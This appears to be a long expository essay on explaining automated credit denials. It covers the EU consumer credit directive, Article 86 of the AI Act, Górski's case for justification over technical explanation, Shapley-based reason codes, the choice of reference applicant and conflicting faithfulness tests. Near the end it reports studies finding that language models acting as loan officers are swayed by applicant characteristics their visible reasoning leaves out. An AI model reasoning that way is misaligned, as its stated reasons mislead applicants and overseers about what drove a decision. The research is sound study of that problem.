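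The same article requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The lender may not use social networks as a source or rely exclusively on the person's credit history. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations of the loan, so it must sometimes refuse. The lender can cite these rules to defend a refusal, and the applicant can dispute in the review whether the lender followed them. A list of influential factors alone would not give the applicant a basis for that argument.

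Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states, including Germany and France, for failing to report full implementation, according to a Cypriot news agency report, CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Spain had still not passed its reform by the second date, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the following day. Applicants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender. In a country with no implementing law, they can still rely on the GDPR, which applies without one.

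Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

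Article 86's starting date is less certain than the directive's. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A National Law Review article of July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Credit scoring is in the earlier group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the system counting as high-risk, and a lender could argue that the right has no effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

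Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. Under its third paragraph, the article applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere, and he reads Article 18(8) of the directive as already providing it. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans, and the consumer loses little as a result.

The best reply is that the words "to the extent" suggest another law displaces Article 86 only as far as that law goes, and the directive does not cover all credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) excludes loans secured by a mortgage on a home. It also protects only consumers, so a self-employed plumber borrowing for a van would fall outside it. The GDPR may cover some of these people, but not where a loan officer uses the score as one consideration among several and makes a real decision. On this reading,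 people covered by neither law could still invoke Article 86. One could also argue that "the main elements of the decision" covers more than an explanation of the assessment, perhaps including a cutoff or a fixed rule. This argument is weaker, because a court could easily find the two rights equivalent in substance.

### Górski's case against technical explanation

Górski's main thesis would matter even if he were wrong about Article 86. He argues that technical explanations do not give borrowers what these laws are meant to provide, and that lenders should have to justify their decisions. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity or passing thoughts that led to a judgment. In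 Górski's view, explainable AI often gives people this kind of description.

Górski points out that many of the available explanation methods were built for developers, who need them to find errors and improve their models. Earlier studies, some of them his own, found that lawyers did not know how to interpret the results. A lender that passes on weights and formulas may therefore formally comply without helping the borrower to act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them to the result by an argument. He compares a bank that buys a score to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge still cannot justify a ruling solely by saying that the expert decided it.

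There is some independent evidence that lawyers find such explanations inadequate. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) presented academics and practitioners working on AI and law with an invented case in which a bank used an automated system to decide on a customer's credit application. The participants saw several machine-made explanations, some giving Shapley values for the factors and others contrastive, showing similar applicants who had received a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires, held six follow-up interviews, and derived themes from the answers.

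The explanations were hard to understand and left out information that the experts wanted. Opinions on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on legality depended closely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights. Another problem raised in the study is that the lender, which chooses the explanation, may have different interests from the applicant who has to rely on it.

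The study included only nine people, chosen for their expertise, so it cannot show how common these views are among lawyers, let alone borrowers. It also covered only the GDPR and was designed while the AI Act was still a draft. None of the explanations described a model's inner steps, so the experts did not judge a mechanistic one. It seems unlikely that they would have found a circuit easier to read than a list of factors. Their mixed reaction is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the data, since contrastive explanations work in much the same way.

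This evidence supports Górski's complaint about presentation better than it supports his remedy. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment already rejects bare formulas and requires instead an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied, which is still an explanation. Górski finds support for a broader duty in the directive's reference to the "significance and effects" of automated processing. But those words seem to concern how the processing affected the decision, and a lender could describe that effect without defending it.

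The greater danger is that a justification can be sound but have nothing to do with the decision. The bank that turned down the cancer patient could write that her spare income was small and cite the directive's rule on likely repayment without mentioning the clinic. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation tools, supported by a layer of logical rules. Without a strict check on what the scoring model had used, such a system could produce a fluent letter of this kind. Judges rationalise too, as Górski acknowledges, but they at least give reasons for decisions they made themselves. The system writing the bank's letter would have had no part in the refusal.

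One of Górski's examples shows why explanation remains necessary. A counterfactual might state that the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had been 50 or younger. This is useless as advice, because nobody can become younger, but it is very strong evidence of age discrimination. The bank would be unlikely to include it in a justification. Applicants need the explanation to challenge the justification, so a duty that required only a justification would protect them less than the present law does.

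### Why public authorities owe legal and factual grounds

Public authorities have only the powers that the law gives them, so they need a legal basis to refuse a benefit or a permit, whereas private lenders can generally turn customers away without citing a law that permits it. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act therefore requires written decisions to state the main factual and legal grounds on which the authority based its decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons. A court can use these grounds to check which rule the authority applied, whether the facts met its conditions, and whether the authority considered everything it had to.

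In an invented case, a benefits office stops a family's housing support because a model gave them a high fraud score. A faultless mechanistic explanation traces the score to two changes of address and a foreign bank account. The statute allows the office to stop payments only if a family's income exceeds a limit or the family withheld documents. Neither the score nor its explanation shows that either condition is met, so the court has nothing to apply the statute to, and the office has to investigate. If it finds that the family withheld documents, it can justify its decision without mentioning the score.

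The second premise of the argument for mechanistic explanations is that the grounds of an automated decision are facts about how the model turned an application into a result. That is plainly too narrow here, because some of the grounds are rules and others are facts about the family. Even full access to the network would not supply them.

Decisions that look justified on legal and factual grounds can still conceal discrimination in who was selected for investigation. If a model directs inspectors mainly to immigrant families, every resulting letter might cite a real missing document and the correct section of the statute. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families while officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". Evidence from inside a model might help expose such bias,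 but comparing how often the model flags different groups would usually be an easier first step.

Courts have sometimes accepted a separate justification in place of an explanation. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, although the company kept its workings secret. As Górski describes the case, the secrecy was acceptable because the decision had a separate rationale. This reasoning holds only if the rationale is independent of the COMPAS score, and a judge who has seen the words "high risk" may not know how much they influenced the sentence.

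The Court of Justice took a stricter view in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers' data. It accepted that opaque AI can make it impossible to trace why a system singled someone out, and that this can deprive the person of an effective remedy in court. The German statute lets an authority omit the reasons for decisions it issues in large numbers or by automatic means, unless the circumstances of the case call for them. This gap matters more now than when the statute was drafted in the 1970s.

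French law comes closest to requiring an account of what happened inside the system. State and colleagues note that France and Hungary have expressly introduced a right to an explanation of automated decisions. French public bodies must, on request, tell people how and to what degree an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it processed, which parameters and weights applied to their case, and which operations it carried out. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that the authority must be able to explain in detail and intelligibly how the processing worked in the individual case. The authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

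A neural network whose weights are fixed after training arguably does not revise its own rules. The authority would still have to explain how the network handled the case, and for a large network, input attribution might not be enough. A reliable mechanistic explanation could then help show that the authority is allowed to use the model, but its officials would still have to identify the rule and the facts for each decision.

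## How the principal reasons for a denial are computed

A lender that uses a scorecard knows how many points each factor earned an applicant, but it still has to work out which factors to name in the notice. For example, a lender might use a scorecard with four factors and a cutoff of 145 points, and reject an applicant who scored 90.

| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants |
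|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Delinquency (late payments) | 15 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit file | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 28 | 27 |
| Total | 90 | 148 | 143 |

The last two columns match the two example methods in the CFPB's comments, which pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. Suppose the notice gives two reasons. Compared with the average for people who scored just above the cutoff, this applicant fell short by 25 points on credit use, 20 on delinquency, 10 on length of file and 3 on inquiries, so the notice lists credit use and delinquency. Compared with the average for all applicants, the shortfalls are 10, 23, 18 and 2, so the notice lists delinquency and length of file.

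Credit use drops from first to third because this lender's applicants as a group score poorly on it. Applicants who only just pass tend to have shorter credit histories, which they offset by using less of their credit. Both lists are arithmetically correct, and both comply.

According to FinRegLab, some lenders use a third method, which measures how far the applicant fell below the maximum points for each factor. If the maximum points here were 60, 40, 75 and 30, the shortfalls would be 40, 25, 45 and 5, and the notice would cite length of file and credit use, a different pair from those the other two methods produce. The lender does not have to recalculate anything when it moves its cutoff, but the method favours factors with a wide range of points, even if hardly anyone earns the maximum. It is also unclear whether a list that shares one reason with each of the CFPB's examples would count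 as "substantially similar" to either.

The lender could avoid the problem by citing all four factors, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require reasons to be listed in order, but it would then tell an applicant who lost two or three points on inquiries that inquiries were a principal reason for the denial. If there were dozens of factors, a short notice could not include them all.

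### Models in which factors interact

A scorecard's score is a sum, so the lender can compare one factor at a time. In a tree-based model, how much credit use adds to the score can depend on whether the file also shows late payments.

Some lenders first dealt with this by building a second, linear model to imitate the complex one and explaining that model instead. FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely regard such explanations as too inaccurate for notices. Shapley values come in several versions. Wells Fargo researchers Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) present a relatively simple one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

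The procedure, called baseline Shapley, starts by grouping related inputs into factors. Grouping prevents contradictions when the lender replaces some of an applicant's inputs with another person's. For example, someone who owes $9,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit uses 90 percent of it. If the lender changed the balance to another person's $1,000 but left the 90 percent alone, the two inputs would conflict, and the model's score would mean little. Grouping also keeps a factor from being left out of the stated reasons because its effect is split among several similar inputs.

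The lender next chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve. Starting from that person's record, it switches one factor at a time to the rejected applicant's value, noting how much the model's output changes at each step, until every factor has been switched. It repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages each factor's changes. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons.

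Nair and colleagues prefer to measure the output as the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), the quantity that a logistic regression adds up. Higher values mean more risk. The share of factor k is then

Eₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S + k) − f(S) ]

K is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out k. f(S) is the log-odds for a hypothetical applicant with the rejected applicant's values on the factors in S and the reference applicant's values on the rest. f(S + k) is the log-odds when factor k also takes the rejected applicant's value. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the factorial fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before k. The shares add up to the full difference in log-odds between the two applicants.

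Two factors can be changed in only two orders, and the lender needs four outputs from the model. In this invented case, the reference applicant's log-odds of default are −3.0 (about a 5 percent chance) and the rejected applicant's are −0.2 (about 45 percent). Giving the reference applicant the rejected applicant's credit use raises the log-odds to −2.5. Giving the reference applicant the rejected applicant's late payments instead raises them to −1.5.

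Credit use: ½ × [(−2.5 + 3.0) + (−0.2 + 1.5)] = ½ × (0.5 + 1.3) = 0.9

Delinquency: ½ × [(−1.5 + 3.0) + (−0.2 + 2.5)] = ½ × (1.5 + 2.3) = 1.9

Delinquency is the leading reason, and the two shares add up to the gap of 2.8. That gap includes 0.8 that arises only when both problems are present. The method splits this 0.8 equally between the two, and Shanklin and colleagues question using that rule for denial notices.

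On a scorecard, the order in which factors are changed doesn't affect the result, because each factor adds the same number of points regardless of the other factors. If the lender averages the results over everyone just above the cutoff, the method is identical to the CFPB's first example. This is a reasonable argument that baseline Shapley is a permitted method, but it doesn't cover models whose factors interact.

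Each added factor doubles the number of model outputs required for each reference applicant, so K factors require 2^K outputs. Ten factors require 1,024 and twenty require about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit.

### Two worked denials

To demonstrate the procedure, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten inputs each and fitted a neural network with three hidden layers. They constrained it so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. Baseline Shapley, an input attribution method, needed only the network's outputs.

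The imaginary lender approved anyone with a predicted default risk of 25 percent or less. One rejected applicant had a risk of 29.4 percent. The age of their oldest account made up 59 percent of the gap between their risk and the reference applicant's, and recent credit inquiries made up 36 percent. Another rejected applicant had a risk of 85.8 percent. Overdue accounts made up 76 percent of this applicant's gap, and age of credit made up 30 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the balance group counted in the applicant's favour, taking off about 5 percent.

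Grouping the inputs changed the second applicant's notice. When the researchers treated the ten inputs separately, the two largest shares went to the number of accounts overdue in the past year and the total amount overdue. A notice limited to two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice and left out age of credit.

According to FinRegLab, most lenders work in the opposite order, calculating a share for each input and then adding up the shares within each group. The two methods can give different results. For this applicant, the three inputs about overdue accounts total 4.55 when calculated separately and 4.48 as a group, a negligible difference. The two balance inputs total −0.17 separately and −0.33 as a group. Neither difference changes the order of the reasons here, but one could in a close case.

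Nair and colleagues also object that tree models divide factors into steps, as scorecards do. Two applicants on opposite sides of a step can receive scores that differ by a fixed amount, however similar the applicants are. Nair and colleagues see no way to justify such a rule to an applicant. On an ordinary scorecard, someone who uses 80.1 percent of their credit may lose points that someone at 79.9 percent keeps. "Credit use" would be an accurate but strange reason for the difference. In a boosted model with many trees, each step may be small.

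### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues write that their method works with any reference point, which is true of the arithmetic, since the shares always add up. They describe a common practice of using the best or nearly best value on each factor, and suggest that a percentile such as the median might be more reasonable. They also consider using the approved profile closest to the rejected applicant, which would show the smallest change that reverses the decision. Each customer would then have a different reference, which they say may be hard to explain. Finding the closest profile also requires a common scale for the factors, and it is not obvious how many months of credit history equal one inquiry.

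The reference applicant for the two denials was built from the 75th percentile of each input and had a default risk of only 1.6 percent, far inside the approved region. In log-odds, the applicant with a risk of 29.4 percent missed the cutoff by 0.22, but the method divided up a gap of 3.24, almost fifteen times as large. Three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.0 to that gap, or about a third each, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. The leading reason was nevertheless age of credit, which explains why this applicant was riskier than an exceptionally safe customer, whereas the lender had decided only that the applicant's risk was above the cutoff.

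Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. They add that the CFPB's first example does this, and that applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of qualifying than from a comparison with someone who qualified easily. This seems right as good practice, but it is weaker as a legal argument because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied, including people the lender rejected.

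Lenders differ in the reference population they use. FinRegLab reports that many tools in SHAP, a popular open-source library for Shapley values, default to a random sample of the data behind the model. Many lenders change this setting to compare rejected applicants only with approved ones, while others use all applicants. Lenders that use neural networks tend to rely on Integrated Gradients, an input attribution method suited to smooth functions, which also requires an explicit reference population.

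### One applicant with two leading reasons

The choice of reference would matter less if sensible references mostly led to the same reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested whether they do in a simulation. (Sudjianto was also one of Nair's co-authors.) They generated credit records with six factors, trained a boosted-tree model, and rejected the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then used baseline Shapley to explain each denial, with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed as references.

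The 50 people were chosen in two ways. One was a random sample from the narrow band of scores just inside the cutoff. The other took the people in that band whom the model treated most like the rejected applicant. The model treats two people alike if they follow the same path to the same end point in many of its decision trees.

One rejected applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue, had last missed a payment a month earlier, and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of $30,809. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The table gives each factor's share of the gap in log-odds.

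| Factor | Against a random sample of narrow passes | Against similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Length of file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Both columns show the same applicant and model, but the main reason for the denial changes with the comparison group. Delinquency is by far the main reason when the applicant is compared with the random sample, where revolving credit does not count against them, but revolving credit leads by a wide margin when the comparison is with similar people.

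The difference comes from the reference applicants. Those in the random sample also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so credit use could not set this applicant apart. Only about half of them had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, and they used only 27 percent of their credit. The total gap hardly changes because all the references came from the same narrow band of scores. People who reached that band despite a late payment had to do better on something else, which here was mostly credit use.

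The length of file row is also odd, because a two-reason notice based on the random sample would cite delinquency and length of credit history to an applicant with 24 years of credit history. Sudjianto and Burakov designed their artificial data so that, at high credit use, a newer file carried less risk than an older one, and the model learned this correctly. But because a notice need not specify the direction in which a factor counted, the applicant would almost certainly conclude that their history was too short.

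Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because it showed the most pronounced change of its kind. Across all the simulated denials, switching from one reference group to the other changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. Because they had written the true risk formula themselves, they could also compare the trained model with it. With the references held fixed, the two gave the same leading reason 93 percent of the time. Replacing the software that built the trees with either of two rival packages left the leading reason unchanged for at least 94 percent of applicants. In this experiment, the choice of reference group affected the notices far more than errors in the model did.

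The 32 percent figure comes from invented data with only six factors, and it could be higher or lower for a real lender. The researchers also analysed real home-equity credit records, but did not compare reference groups there. Still, both groups were reasonable choices, and because both consisted of people close to the cutoff, Shanklin and colleagues' argument would not settle which to use. Sudjianto and Burakov write that "neither choice follows from the Shapley allocation rule", and they leave the decision to the lender.

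The random sample is easier to defend under the regulation because it is closest to the CFPB's first example. It also holds everyone to the same standard. The similar group gives more individual advice, since it shows how people with the same problem passed. But matching on a problem tends to remove it from the explanation. If the lender compared this applicant only with people who had identical late payments, delinquency would contribute exactly zero, even though it had raised the score. A lender could therefore keep a factor out of its notices by choosing references who share it, and the contributions would still add up.

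### What a factor adds to the score and what it says about risk

Sudjianto and Burakov mainly study a measure of how informative a factor is about a particular person's chance of default. They state explicitly that it does not produce principal reasons, so using it would not avoid the choice.

It builds on the weight of evidence, a traditional tool for making scorecards. In an invented example, 30 percent of people who later defaulted were using nearly all their credit, compared with 10 percent of those who repaid. Heavy use then has a weight of log(30/10), or about 1.1. Everyone who uses nearly all their credit gets this same weight, whatever else is in their file.

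The conditional weight of evidence is specific to the person. It is the change in the log-odds of default when an analyst who already knows everything else in the record learns this factor as well:

Wⱼ = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without factor j

In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, people who match an applicant on everything except revolving credit have a 10 percent chance of default, and the applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, which makes them 2.25 times as high, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. Revolving credit is left out by averaging over the balances and limits of people whose records are otherwise the same, not by setting the card balance to zero.

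A factor's conditional weight can differ a lot from its share of the score gap. Late payments, inquiries and heavy card use are all signs of financial trouble, so anyone who knows about two of them learns less from the third. Among the rejected applicants in the simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average, but its conditional weight was only 0.19. For the applicant with two leading reasons, the conditional weight was 2.01 for delinquency, 1.05 for revolving credit and 0.04 for length of file. Both competing reasons were therefore real signs of risk, while the long credit history added almost no information about risk, even though it had a share of 0.40 in one comparison.

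A lender's notice has to describe what the lender scored, even if the model penalises a factor more than the evidence warrants, so the 2.01 does not prove that delinquency was the true reason. The problem is clearer when a model uses two inputs that record the same late payment. Once an analyst knows one, the other adds nothing, so each has a conditional weight of zero. A lender that chose its reasons by conditional weight would leave out the late payment altogether.

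The measure also compares the applicant with people whose records are otherwise the same, so the result depends on which people the lender can observe. Lenders usually know the outcome only for customers they approved. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy had screened out many people with high balances and late payments. When Sudjianto and Burakov calculated conditional weights for the remaining population, rejected applicants' weights were higher by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

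Conditional weights may be more useful to a credit analyst than to an applicant, since they show which parts of a file carry separate information. They are less suited to checking whether the model is sound. The more accurate of the main methods for estimating them starts from the full model's predictions, so if the model is wrong about a factor, the estimate could be wrong too. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this method only with a model that fitted well.

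### What the points and the cutoff leave open

The second premise of the argument for mechanistic explanations is that the grounds of an automated decision are facts about how the model turned this application into this result. The scorecard is the most favourable case for that premise because its whole mechanism is visible. The card assigns 20 points for credit use, 15 for delinquency, 30 for length of file and 25 for inquiries, and the lender compares the total with 145. None of these steps involves another applicant, yet identifying the two principal reasons required comparing this applicant with somebody else.

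If the lender names the factors that earned the fewest points, here delinquency and credit use, it is implicitly comparing each factor's points with zero, which is arbitrary on a scorecard. The developer could add 20 points to every band of credit use and subtract 20 from every band of length of file without changing any applicant's total or any decision. But this applicant would then have 40 points for credit use and 10 for length of file, so the two lowest factors would be length of file and delinquency.

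The 145-point cutoff does not supply the comparison needed to select the reasons, even though the decision was about whether the applicant reached it. The applicant was 55 points short, and the cutoff does not determine which factors those points should have come from. With the maximum points given earlier, no single factor could have made up all 55, but full points on any two of credit use, delinquency and length of file would have been enough. The three methods of selecting reasons produced these same three pairs, and the cutoff gives no ground for preferring one of them.

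So the second premise needs to add that the grounds in a notice depend on both the model and a comparison that somebody chose. The reasons are still not arbitrary, because once the lender has fixed the reference group, a factor's share has a definite value that the lender can get right or wrong. Some answers are also wrong on any sensible comparison. For example, inquiries came last under all three methods, so a notice that gave them as the only principal reason would be inaccurate. The lender has the most freedom over the ranking of factors near the top of the list, which are the ones that applicants see.

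Because of that freedom, a lender should choose its reference group before it sees individual denials, and record why it chose that one. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison gave the most convenient reasons for each applicant. An examiner could check the notices against that record, but an applicant could not, because the CFPB's comments do not require a lender to disclose its reference group.

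A lender with a complete mechanistic explanation of its neural network would still have to choose a baseline for comparison, as it already does with a scorecard. If researchers found that an internal feature for financial distress was strongly active when the network processed an application, they would need to decide which applicants' level of activity counts as normal before they could call distress a reason for the denial. A mechanistic explanation could be more helpful in grouping inputs under a stated reason. FinRegLab advises lenders to check that the label on a group of inputs reflects what is happening in the model. A lender that prints "recent delinquencies" for a dozen inputs assumes that they play roughly the same role in the model, but evidence from inside the network might show that half of them do something else.

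## What makes a stated reason faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a given input, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Few applicants would find "time of application" a convincing reason for rejection, even if the model penalised them for it. "Insufficient income" is plausible in almost any rejection letter, even if the lender's model never used income.

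A lender can check whether a notice is plausible by showing it to readers, but checking whether the notice is faithful requires comparing it with the model. Researchers have proposed many ways to make that comparison.

### Three tests that disagree

Three common tests change the application and measure how the score changes. The score of application x is s(x), and a higher score counts more towards denial. Removing a factor means setting it to the reference applicant's value.

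Infidelity applies to an input attribution, which assigns a number φ to each factor. It measures how badly those numbers predict the fall in the score when the inputs change:

Infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

I is a change to the inputs, drawn from a set the tester chooses. φ·I is the predicted fall in the score, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

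Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set R of named factors, such as the reasons in a notice:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the score drops when only the named factors remain. A low figure is good because it suggests that those factors were enough to produce the result. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score drops when the named factors are removed, and a high figure is good because it suggests that the result depended on them.

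Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three tests can contradict one another, using a model with four yes-or-no inputs. In credit terms, the inputs are four problems an applicant can have: heavy credit use, late payments, a short credit file and many inquiries. An applicant with all four scores 20, and an applicant with one or none scores 0. For the applicant with all four, fixing only credit use lowers the score by 12, fixing only late payments by 3, only the short file by 2, and only the inquiries by 1. An applicant with only two problems scores 1 for heavy credit use and late payments, 7 for late payments and a short file, 6 for a short file and many inquiries, and 5 for heavy credit use and many inquiries.

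The table compares three attributions for this applicant. The numbers are in the order credit use, late payments, file length, inquiries. Each notice names the two factors with the largest numbers.

| Attribution | Factors named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | Credit use, late payments | 0 | 19 | 14 |
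| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | Late payments, file length | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | File length, inquiries | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. B beats C on sufficiency but loses to it on comprehensiveness. A exactly predicts the effect of correcting any one problem, yet an applicant with only the two problems it lists would score 1 out of 20. These differences are not due to measurement error, since every figure is exact, or to an erratic model, since adding a problem never lowers the score.

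Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because factors interact. On a scorecard, where a factor adds the same points whatever else is in the file, the two tests would always rank notices in the same order. Infidelity could still rank them differently, because it grades the size of the numbers as well as their ranking.

### What a list of reasons claims

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices in every test: which altered applications to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In the example, infidelity changes one factor at a time, gives a better score when the explanation closely predicts the model's response, and averages the squared errors. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and gives a better score when the model's output falls further. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published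 tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

One explanation for why researchers have so many tests is that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A notice that names credit use and late payments might mean that the denial depended on those factors, or that they would have been enough to cause it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, and one may be true while the other is false. Somebody therefore has to decide which claim the notice makes, and justify that decision by the notice's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

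This is convincing for the tests they examine, but the common ground they find is partly a result of their framework, which admits only tests that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model computes its output in the way the explanation describes, but they set aside tests that alter the model itself. No choice of altered inputs would settle a dispute with someone who holds that view.

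### The notice that leaves out the biggest correction

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to the Wells Fargo procedure, which picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. They show that it implies a test of faithfulness for a notice N:

Faithfulness of N = correlation between s(x) − s(x with D removed) and the share of N's factors that are in D

D is a group of factors, and the correlation is computed over all groups except the empty one and the full set, with weights that depend on the group's size. The bank's procedure selects exactly the notices with the highest correlation among those of the same length. A lender that uses the procedure therefore adopts a particular idea of a good reason, whether or not it intends to.

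In their example, a short credit history and heavy credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit use or the length of history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit use figure is a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

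Whether the notice is faithful depends on the test:

| Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are removed | Rise in log-odds if only these are present |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, credit use | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, credit use | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley notice names the best pair of reasons by sufficiency, because an applicant with only those two problems would come closest to the full score. A notice that names delinquency and credit use is better by comprehensiveness.

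The lender could avoid the problem by stating the interacting pair as one reason, "short credit history with heavy credit use", which would rank first with an effect of 4. The comments don't appear to forbid this, but it becomes difficult when dozens of factors interact in overlapping groups.

Lenders that rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would help, as the example may suggest they should, can miss important factors. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose both are adverse for this applicant. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero. A lender that ranked factors by individual effects would omit both, even if the penalty was the largest in the file. Shapley values would at least give each factor half of the penalty.

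A similar problem arises when several grounds are each enough for a denial. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a notice can follow the guidance to give no more than four reasons and still offer no recourse, because the applicant could address all four and still be denied on other grounds. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles all these cases.

A lender would therefore do well to look for interactions in its model before it chooses a ranking.

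### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can write reasons for its own decisions, and a lender might be tempted to copy them into the notice. Some of these reasons are easy to test. If the stated reason for a rejection is missing proof of income, the lender can add the proof and run the model again.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test of this kind on six small open models. The models answered trivia questions by choosing among short profiles, then named a rival they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model ruled out a 1921 film because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, and the model switched to that film. (The sentence was false, but the complaint was only that the information was missing.)

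Any edit might change a model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and both kinds of sentence in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. With three models and four options, the model chose the rival after the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence in 25 cases, and the reverse happened in 7. In about 350 other cases, the two sentences led to the same result. The difference between 25 and 7 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences with six options (32 against 15) and with three other models (10 against 6) were not.

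With six options, an irrelevant sentence drew the choice to the named rival much more often than the identical sentence drew it to the unmentioned option (36 cases against 9). This was the strongest result, and it was unrelated to the stated reasons. The two kinds of sentence also differed in how naturally they read, and the main effect weakened among the pairs closest in naturalness. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Even a clear failure to switch would not prove a reason false, since other grounds might have been sufficient for the model's decision.

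A simpler check, comparing the stated reason with the file, may be more useful to lenders. In about 32 percent of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact that the model listed as missing. A lender could catch the equivalent mistake, a rejection for missing proof of income when the proof is in the file, without rerunning the model.

### Grounds that the reasoning leaves out

Supplying a missing fact tests only the reasons a model gives. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models leave out of their visible reasoning, the text they write before answering. They had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications and compared versions of each application that differed in one characteristic. They counted the characteristic as an unstated influence if it significantly shifted approvals and the reasoning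 cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

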